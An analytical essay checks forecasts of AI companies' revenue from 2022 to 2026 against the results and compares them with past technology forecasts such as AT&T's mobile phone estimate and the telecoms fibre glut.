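OpenAI's 2022 revenue forecast seems to have left out ChatGPT. In 2024 the company expected revenue of $3.7 billion for the year, including $2.7 billion from ChatGPT. The remaining $1 billion is exactly what OpenAI had forecast in 2022 for its whole business. ChatGPT was about two weeks old when Reuters reported that forecast, and Alan Cowen, a former Google researcher, told Reuters he didn't think OpenAI had "intended to make a business out of ChatGPT". The exact match is partly luck, since ChatGPT's fame also brought in developers who bought direct access to the models.

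The AI Digest survey's median forecast was too low partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure. That figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's run rate from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth, and the same growth from the correct starting figure would have given $21.8 billion. The outdated figure therefore explains about $5.8 billion of the $14.4 billion shortfall.

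Anthropic's growth explains most of the rest. Its run rate grew tenfold in 2025, adding about $6 billion more than 3.4-fold growth would have. OpenAI grew about 3.6-fold, close to the median forecast for the group. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the survey, also considered whether respondents had confused run rates with annual revenue. Of the 33 who explained their forecasts, nine clearly referred to run rates and only two to a full year's revenue, so confusion was probably not the main cause.

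Many forecasters assume that the recent growth rate will continue. Epoch AI's forecast for OpenAI, which assumed that revenue would grow 3.2-fold a year, was almost exactly right for 2025. But it looked only about four months ahead, and OpenAI's growth was unusually steady.

The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing faster. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that it grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual pace of 7.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. The table shows what a forecaster would have predicted by assuming the previous year's growth rate would continue.

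| Date | Forecast from the previous year's growth | Combined run rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| August 2026 | About $80 billion | $105 billion |
| End of 2026 | $141 billion | $131 billion at the latest count |

A forecast that looked much too low in August could be about right in December. You and Bye had already noticed signs of slower growth. The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, but then took about four months to double again.

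Anthropic's plan for 2026 may turn out the same way. In May its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen 80-fold growth in the first quarter, according to Metatrends' *Tracking the Singularity* (2026). The 80-fold figure must be an annual rate, because revenue that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year. If the plan was for ten times the $9 billion run rate of late 2025, the target for the end of 2026 was $90 billion, and Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion with two months left.

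### Whether models improved faster than expected

Revenue could also have beaten forecasts because the models improved faster than forecasters expected. The AI Digest survey is a good way to check this explanation, because respondents also predicted what the best scores on five tests of AI ability would be at the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
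| Fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Difficult mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined run rate | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Respondents underestimated progress on two of the tests but overestimated it on fixing bugs, the test closest to the programming work that many businesses were buying. Most of these scores can't go above 100%, which limits how far forecasts can fall short, so the errors are not directly comparable with the error on revenue. Still, the table provides little evidence that respondents underestimated revenue because they expected much weaker models.

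Cotra's forecasts are clearer evidence. Cotra overestimated AI's scores on nearly every test except FrontierMath, yet predicted little more than half the actual revenue run rate. AI Futures Project found a similar pattern when it graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the scenario's quantitative measures, mostly of computing power and AI capabilities, advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. In a later comment on Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's writers says that revenue has since moved further ahead.

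So in 2025, customers paid more than these forecasters expected for models that did no better than expected on these measures. The tests may not have measured improvements that customers cared about, such as agents' greater reliability on long tasks. Or businesses may have adopted AI faster than expected.

You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That could help explain the surge in 2026, but it explains little of the survey's error, because Opus 4.5 came out only about a month before the deadline. Claude Code's run rate at the end of 2025 was at most about $1.25 billion, less than a tenth of the amount by which the median forecast was too low.

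They compare the surge to ChatGPT's launch, after which OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in a year before growth slowed to threefold. If AI revenue grows in bursts like these, forecasts that extend the recent trend will be too low just before a burst and too high just after it. How long the growth lasts depends partly on whether each improvement in the models leads to more adoption, or whether customers are still catching up with what AI could already do. If they are still catching up, growth would slow once most of them had done so, even if the models kept improving.

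A revenue forecast can also be about right for the wrong reasons. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the revenue path in *AI 2027*, extended OpenAI's early growth and then adjusted for competition and other factors, as it explains in Gradient Flow's *OpenAI's $125B Claim*. It had found that most of OpenAI's revenue came from ChatGPT rather than from sales to developers. But it estimated that ChatGPT had 27 million paying subscribers in April 2025, when the real number was 20 million, according to *Comments on "AI 2027"*, a critique of the scenario. By 2026 Anthropic had the most revenue of any AI company, nearly four fifths of it from customers who paid by use.

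### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Four forecasts for 2026 and January 2027 are still unresolved. One is a question, not a prediction, from Peter Walker, who runs the start-up data team at Carta, an equity-management software company. After Anthropic's run rate reached $14 billion, Walker (2026), in *Anthropic Revenue Hit 14 Billion Run Rate by February 2026*, asked whether it would be at $150 billion in January 2027, roughly what another year of tenfold growth would produce.

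| Forecaster and date | Quantity | Forecast | Latest figure | Latest figure ÷ forecast (unresolved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Leading company's revenue in 2026 | $35 billion | $40 billion by the end of October | 1.1 and rising |
| Cotra, around the start of 2026 | Combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, December 2026 | $110 billion | $131 billion without xAI | 1.2 |
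| Walker, February 2026 (a question) | Anthropic's run rate, January 2027 | $150 billion | $81 billion in October | 0.5 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Its run rate, end of 2026 | At least $70 billion | About $50 billion in November | 0.7 |

Anthropic's revenue has already passed the $35 billion figure in *AI 2027*. The company earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, and October's run rate implies another $6.8 billion. The Manifold prediction market question *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* gives the scenario's figure as $45 billion, which Anthropic would have passed in late November at October's pace.

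Cotra's forecast of $110 billion is likely to be too low again, though by less than before. Cotra describes it as a roughly fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times the $30.5 billion of December 2025. A fivefold increase would be about $153 billion. Cotra also gave a range of $60 billion to $300 billion, with a one-in-five chance of a result below it and the same chance of one above. The result will almost certainly fall within that range, but the range is wide enough to include both a disappointing year and an extraordinary one.

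Anthropic would have to grow by about 23% a month from the end of October to reach $150 billion by the end of January. At its recent pace of 8% a month, it would reach about $102 billion.

OpenAI gave investors its target of at least $70 billion while trying to raise $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI年化收入剑指700亿美元，企业业务成引擎*. The target became public a day after the news that September's run rate was only about $50 billion, as Dina (2026) recounts in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*. The purpose is clear from the headline of Rao (2026), *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*. But forecasts meant to impress investors aren't always too high. OpenAI's 2022 forecast also came from a pitch to investors, and it was much too low.

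Growth at a constant percentage rate from $50 billion to $70 billion over three months would have taken OpenAI's run rate to about $62.6 billion by the end of November, close to what the company had expected internally. The run rate stayed flat instead, so it would have to grow by 40% in December to reach $70 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Trails Internal Year-End Revenue-Growth Target as 2026 Nears* (2026) notes that the final result is still unknown.

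The $70 billion that Mills reported in September doesn't count towards this target, because it included gross sales through partners, while the target starts from the lower figure of $50 billion. Treating the two figures as the same measure would make it seem that OpenAI had nearly met its year-end target before announcing it.

OpenAI's forecasts for 2030 are much harder to judge. The company projects revenue of $284 billion, including $102 billion from advertising. Reaching that total would require average growth of 85% a year from 2025. The Information questions whether anyone can take such distant forecasts seriously, and cites the investor Jim Chanos, a well-known sceptic, who suggested they might be "just guesses".

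### What sceptics predicted

The most influential sceptical estimate of AI revenue was not a forecast. David Cahn, of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, worked out in September 2023 how much revenue the industry would need to justify its spending on chips. His method, which Cahn explains in *AI’s $200B Question*, has three steps:

- Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, would soon be selling them at a rate of $50 billion a year.
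- Energy and other data-centre costs would double that to $100 billion.
- Businesses that used the chips would need a 50% profit margin, so they would have to sell $200 billion of products.

Cahn then subtracted generous estimates of what the large technology companies might earn from AI, and found a gap of at least $125 billion. In June 2024 he repeated the calculation in Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*, and the gap had grown to $500 billion.

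One year's chips would have to earn the $200 billion over their working lives. If they last five years, that is $40 billion a year. But if companies buy the same number of chips every year, after five years they will have five sets in use and will need $200 billion a year. By June 2026 the industry's annualized revenue had reached $175 billion, close to what Cahn's 2023 calculation required, but companies were by then buying far more chips.

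In *AI's $1.5T Question*, Cahn (2026) estimates that the industry needs $1.5 trillion in revenue to earn back one year's spending, 7.5 times the requirement in 2023. Over the same period, revenue at the leading model makers grew from about $1 billion a year, nearly all of it OpenAI's, to a combined run rate of more than $100 billion. Revenue has grown much faster than the requirement, but the gap between them in dollars is wider than ever. Cahn writes that "we should all stand in awe" of Anthropic's growth, and he thinks coding gives the industry a clearer way to earn back its investment.

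Cahn also made some real predictions. In 2023 he expected the shortage of AI chips to turn into a glut, and in 2024 he wrote that the shortage had almost ended. He also expected Nvidia's next chip to bring "a final surge in demand". But computing capacity was scarce again in the autumn of 2026, and Cahn's formula implies that Nvidia's annual pace of sales rose from about $150 billion in 2024 to $375 billion in 2026. He gave no date for the end of the surge, so he could still be right.

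In 2025 *Comments on “AI 2027”* called it implausible that OpenAI's revenue would reach $140 billion in 2027, because OpenAI itself didn't expect to pass $125 billion until 2029. OpenAI's run rate is now $50 billion, far below $140 billion. But the AI 2027 scenario is about whichever company leads the industry, and Anthropic would earn about $160 billion in 2027 if it kept growing by 8% a month. The scenario's revenue forecast could therefore prove right even if OpenAI falls short.

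In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its annual revenue run rate had passed $30 billion. The writer Ed Zitron doubted the figure, but Willison argued at the time that the company was unlikely to lie to its investors and that a share prospectus would reveal the real numbers. The prospectus later showed second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion a year, which makes a run rate of $30 billion at the start of that quarter believable.

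### Forecasts of data-centre investment

Forecasts of how much cloud companies will invest measure the supply of AI, although they are often quoted as evidence of demand. Cahn cites forecasts of about $750 billion for the largest cloud companies' data centres in 2026. IEEE ComSoc's *The AI Infrastructure Build-Out* gives a projection of about $800 billion for the five largest companies' total capital spending, which is more than their operations bring in. Spending above these forecasts would not show that customers bought more AI, only that the companies expected them to.

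Chip sales also measure supply. Dubach found that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom were selling data-centre chips at a rate of $254 billion a year in 2025, roughly four times the business AI revenue he could trace. Counting those sales as AI revenue would have made a forecast look very successful before most of the chips had earned their buyers any revenue.

The new data centres would need about $3.7 trillion of annual revenue by 2032 to earn a 10% return, according to an analysis for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, cited by IEEE ComSoc. Revenue would have to grow by about 66% a year for six years to reach that level from June 2026's annual pace of $175 billion. Like Cahn's figures, the $3.7 trillion is the revenue needed for a profit, not a prediction.

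SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025) predicts a total of just under $2 trillion of AI revenue by 2030, against nearly $4 trillion of investment. It predicts that annual revenue won't overtake annual investment until 2032. The outcomes aren't known yet, and investment could turn out higher than forecast while revenue turns out lower.

Companies can revise their investment plans quickly. OpenAI had said it was committed to more than $1.4 trillion of infrastructure, but by February 2026 it was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, according to Fortune (2026).

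### Limits of the record

Seven of the eight forecasts that have come due were too low or almost exactly right, but the sample is small, and it is biased because people remember forecasts about companies that became famous. Humane's hope of selling 100,000 AI Pins in a year was also a forecast of demand for AI, and it was far too high, but lists of AI forecasts rarely include it. Forecasts by start-ups that failed before releasing a product are even harder to find.

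A fairer record includes every forecast someone made and is chosen before the results are known. The AI Digest survey provides such a record for one year, and the annual State of AI Report (separate from OpenRouter's similarly named study) provides one for a longer period. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions about AI from 2018 to 2025, rating 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. Few of these are likely to concern revenue, so they can't show whether revenue forecasts tend to be too low. But they are a reminder that a complete list has many more ordinary errors than a list of famous forecasts.

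The forecasts in the two tables also depend on very few companies. OpenAI or Anthropic determines the result of all twelve, with a small contribution from xAI in two. Five of the eight forecasts that have come due are for 2025, and OpenAI's growth that year affected all five. If each forecast were equally likely to be too low or too high, independently of the others, the chance of at least seven out of eight being too low would be about 3.5%. If 2023, 2024 and 2025 instead count as three results from one boom, the chance of all three being too low is 12.5%, which is not very unlikely.

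Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. After underestimating revenue for 2025, Cotra based the forecast for 2026 on the faster growth actually seen in 2025, and Walker asked about another year of tenfold growth. Once people expect growth that fast, even an ordinary slowdown would make their forecasts too high. A long run of forecasts that were too low is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be too.

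Growth at recent rates also can't last for long. If Anthropic and OpenAI kept tripling their revenue every year, their combined revenue would equal today's world economy in about six years, according to a calculation by You and Bye, who don't consider this a reasonable forecast. Unless AI transforms the whole economy by then, forecasts that keep extending the trend will eventually be far too high.

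## Earlier technology forecasts that proved too high or too low

Most forecasts of AI revenue since 2022 have been too low, but past underestimates can be a poor guide to whether later forecasts will also be too low. Forecasters in the American telephone industry badly underestimated how many people would buy mobile phones, and within twenty years others in the industry badly overestimated how fast internet traffic would grow.

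### The forecast of 900,000 mobile phones

In about 1980, a forecast prepared for AT&T, which then ran most of America's telephone system, predicted that 900,000 Americans would use mobile phones in 2000. The actual number was about 109 million, 121 times as many.

People often repeat this story, but they disagree about who made the forecast. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion*, from August 1993, attributes it to an unnamed consultant whose study apparently persuaded AT&T executives to play down mobile phones. Soon afterwards Sisodia, a business professor, credited AT&T's own Bell Labs. A company history, *AT&T Wireless Services, Inc*, traces the figure to a document AT&T filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), where the cable company McCaw found it in 1981. Later versions name the consulting firm McKinsey. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*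 dates the forecast to 1980, and So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* changes it to a worldwide forecast.

The worldwide version is almost certainly a mistake, because the older accounts all describe an American forecast. The other versions could all be partly right if AT&T hired a consultant and then used the result in its filing. It's unclear how much the forecast mattered. AT&T let the regional phone companies take the mobile business when it was split up in 1984. An interviewee named Kennedy recalls in RCR Wireless' *Breaking Ma Bell*, "They were very casual about the cellular business." If that attitude was widespread, AT&T might have given up the business even without the forecast.

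Early forecasts of mobile phone use were typically too low. In *Mobile phones*, an article for Fortune, Leinster (1984) expected nearly a million American subscribers by 1990, even if prices stayed high. The FCC wrote in 1995 that when it first licensed the service, "no one predicted that the service would be as popular as it has become." Forecasts were still too low after millions of people had bought phones. According to RCR Wireless, the industry expected in 1993 that there would be about 36 million subscribers by the end of 1997.

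| Forecast | Subscribers expected | Result | Result ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| For AT&T, about 1980, for 2000 | 0.9 million | 109 million | 121 |
| Leinster, 1984, for 1990 | Nearly 1 million | 5.3 million | More than 5 |
| Industry projections, 1993, for the end of 1997 | 36 million | 57 million | 1.6 |

The 1990 result comes from University of Minnesota slides on how quickly people adopt new technology. The 1997 result covers all wireless customers, a slightly broader group than the forecast covered.

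The errors shrank partly because the later forecasts looked less far ahead and partly because forecasters had more evidence. In 1980 no American company was selling cellular service, so there were no sales to extrapolate. Waiting lists for an older kind of mobile phone service were a sign of demand, though. That service had so few radio channels that customers in New York could wait years for a connection, so a count of existing subscribers would have understated how many people wanted a mobile phone.

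According to So What?, bulky handsets and poor batteries put the forecasters off. If so, they judged the phones of 1980 correctly but wrongly assumed that people in 2000 would be offered the same ones. A 1999 retrospective in RCR Wireless reports that the number of subscribers passed a million less than four years after the service went on sale in October 1983. That was more than twelve years before the forecast's deadline.

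### The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days

Margherio, Henry and colleagues wrote in *The Emerging Digital Economy*, an April 1998 report from the US Department of Commerce, that "traffic on the Internet has been doubling every 100 days." They credited the estimate to UUNET, one of the largest carriers of long-distance internet traffic. That rate is about 12.5-fold growth a year.

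In 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that data traffic was doubling every three or four months. The claim described the recent past, but businesses used it as a forecast. Crowe took it as proof that America would soon run short of optical fibre, the glass strands that carry data over long distances.

Better figures were already public. Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), both at AT&T's research laboratory, estimated in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* that traffic was growing by about 100% a year. In *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, Odlyzko (2002) estimated that traffic on the main American networks grew about 17-fold between December 1997 and December 2001, which is consistent with that rate. If traffic had doubled every 100 days, it would have grown about 25,000-fold.

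The faster rate had been roughly true for a short time. Odlyzko's figures show monthly traffic rising from about 16 terabytes in December 1994 to 1,500 in December 1996, or nearly tenfold a year. Growth then slowed to about a doubling each year, but people kept quoting the old rate.

Simple arithmetic would have shown that internet traffic was not doubling every three months. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if it had done so from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of the world's internet users would have been using about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most of them had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

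Many experienced network engineers knew that the claim was false. In 2010 Odlyzko asked engineers what they had believed at the time, and Young (2010) reproduces Odlyzko's summary of the replies in *off-topic*. Engineers at large companies could see from their own traffic and equipment orders that UUNET's figure was impossible. Some kept quiet out of loyalty to colleagues, and others found the claim useful when asking for bigger budgets. Newcomers at small companies were more likely to believe it, because their own traffic sometimes grew that fast. One recalled a thousandfold increase in two years.

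People can make the same mistake with AI by treating one fast-growing seller or marketplace as the whole market. Use of one model on OpenRouter rose almost 14-fold during a discount in 2026, but total spending on AI did not rise nearly that much.

### Why companies laid too much fibre

Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, companies increased the length of long-distance fibre in the United States about fivefold. Engineers also learned to send many more colours of light through each strand, which raised its capacity about 100-fold. Together these changes made possible about 500 times as much capacity, while demand grew only about fourfold.

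Demand for long-distance capacity grew more slowly than internet traffic because the internet used only a tenth of that capacity in 1997. Phone calls and companies' private data used the rest. Odlyzko's 1997 figures for each type of use account for the fourfold increase.

| Use | Share of capacity in 1997 | Annual growth | Size after four years (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
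| Private data networks | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Phone calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | – | 399 |

So investors made two mistakes. They greatly overestimated the internet's growth, and they applied that growth rate to the whole network.

Some also believed that new capacity would create its own demand, as a strong Jevons effect would imply. Jack Grubman, a Wall Street telecoms analyst, said that "capacity actually creates demand in this business". Odlyzko tested this idea on the link between Switzerland's university network and the United States. When the network tripled the link's capacity in December 1998, traffic briefly grew a little faster, then returned to its usual growth rate. Over almost five years, traffic grew by 88% a year and capacity by 165%, so the share of the link's capacity in use kept falling.

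### How use grew while investors lost money

*Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End* (Mark, 2002) reports that the price of bandwidth between major American and European cities fell by about 70% a year for three years. At that rate, a company had to sell 3.3 times as much capacity each year to earn the same revenue. Many companies had planned for falling prices, but not for such a large fall. Lightwave's *Bandwidth price collapse* reports that wholesale capacity was selling for 99% less than when its owners had built their networks two or three years earlier.

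Even a company with an accurate forecast of demand could fail. Odlyzko, who advised on lawsuits after the crash, gives the example of Global Crossing in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, an online discussion among network engineers. The company, which laid a cable under the Atlantic, correctly planned for traffic to double every year. Its mistake was to assume that rivals would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. Several rivals got them, encouraged by the belief that traffic was growing far faster than it was. Global Crossing had also expanded into networks on land, which added to its problems.

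Customers also kept spending. According to the University of Minnesota slides, total American telecoms revenue rose 23%, from $246 billion in 1998 to $302 billion in 2001, while internet traffic grew more than eightfold. Revenue then fell by 2.7% in 2002. Odlyzko explains in another presentation that equipment suppliers had the worst losses because network owners had bought far more than they needed and stopped ordering. In *Traffic Growth and Network Spending*, Odlyzko (2002) concluded that "the Internet is growing vigorously, but spending isn't."

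The long-distance networks also accounted for a small part of businesses' spending on internet connections. Odlyzko estimated that carrying all of America's internet traffic between cities would cost about $2 billion a year at 2002 prices, out of the roughly $15 billion that businesses spent. Most of that spending went to the local links to each customer.

Customers benefited greatly from the telecoms crash. Fortune's *Telecom investors the 21st century's biggest chumps* (2011) reports that the number of American homes with fast internet connections rose from 2 million to 74 million while the country's total telecoms bill fell. One analyst estimated that American telecoms networks destroyed nearly $200 billion of their investors' wealth over the decade to 2010.

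### Expert systems and driverless cars

The AI industry has had its own disappointments. Its main commercial product in the 1980s was expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. The best known, XCON, checked orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. Many other companies hoped for similar results, but the programs were expensive to maintain because specialists had to write and update thousands of rules for each new use. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that many expert systems ran on collapsed because cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same work.

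Driverless cars took longer to develop than some companies expected. In 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that they would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. Five years later, people were still driving nearly all of them, and Lyft had sold its self-driving division. In 2021 General Motors told investors that Cruise, its driverless-taxi company, could earn $50 billion a year by 2030. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024.

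### What AI has in common with each case

The table compares the cases on whether the product already worked, whether prices later fell and whether buyers were already paying.

| Case | Product already worked | Prices fell | Buyers already paying | Growth compared with expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones, about 1980 | Yes, but not yet on sale | Yes | Only for the older service | Much higher |
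| Mobile phones, 1993 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Higher |
| Internet traffic, 1998 | Yes | Yes, very quickly | Yes | Much lower |
| Expert systems, 1980s | For some narrow tasks | Yes for computers, less so for upkeep | Yes | Lower |
| Driverless cars, 2016 | Only in tests | No established price | Hardly any | Much lower |

Today's AI services work, customers pay tens of billions of dollars a quarter for them, and the price of a given level of ability is falling fast. This makes them very different from the driverless cars of 2016. But mobile phones in 1993 and the internet in 1998 also had these three features, and forecasts were too low for mobile phones and far too high for the internet. The features are good evidence that a market will survive, but they don't show whether a particular forecast is too high.

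AI is improving quickly, as mobile phones were in 1980, so forecasts that assume customers will be buying today's product may be too low. As with expert systems, AI agents' success in one field, programming, may not carry over to office work that is harder to check. Agents that still need close supervision are more like driverless cars, because customers may not save much until the agents can work unattended.

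The fibre boom is the closest match for the building of AI data centres. In both cases, several rival companies ordered capacity years ahead at the same time, based on recent growth. The shortage of computing in 2026 doesn't rule out a glut, because the fibre boom also followed a real shortage. Engineers cited by Odlyzko recalled that growth slowed in 1997 partly because suppliers couldn't deliver enough equipment.

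Most of the extra fibre capacity came from better technology rather than new cables, and AI capacity could grow the same way. Suppose companies double their chips, and more efficient models let each chip serve five times as many tokens. Capacity would rise tenfold. If customers wanted only four times as many tokens at current prices, 60% of the capacity would be idle until prices fell.

AI companies' customers increasingly pay by the token, so extra use brings in more money than it did when internet users paid flat monthly fees. But AI chips probably lose their value sooner than fibre-optic cables do. Even when fibre went unused, network owners could later pull better fibre through the same empty pipes.

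These cases are all well known because the forecasts were very wrong, so they can't show how often technology forecasts are too high or too low. But they suggest how one kind of error can lead to the other. One of Odlyzko's informants seems to have recalled that before the surge of 1995 and 1996, engineers at a large internet company routinely doubled the marketing team's traffic forecasts because they were too low. At the height of the boom, the marketing team was telling the engineers to build twice as much as the engineers thought necessary.
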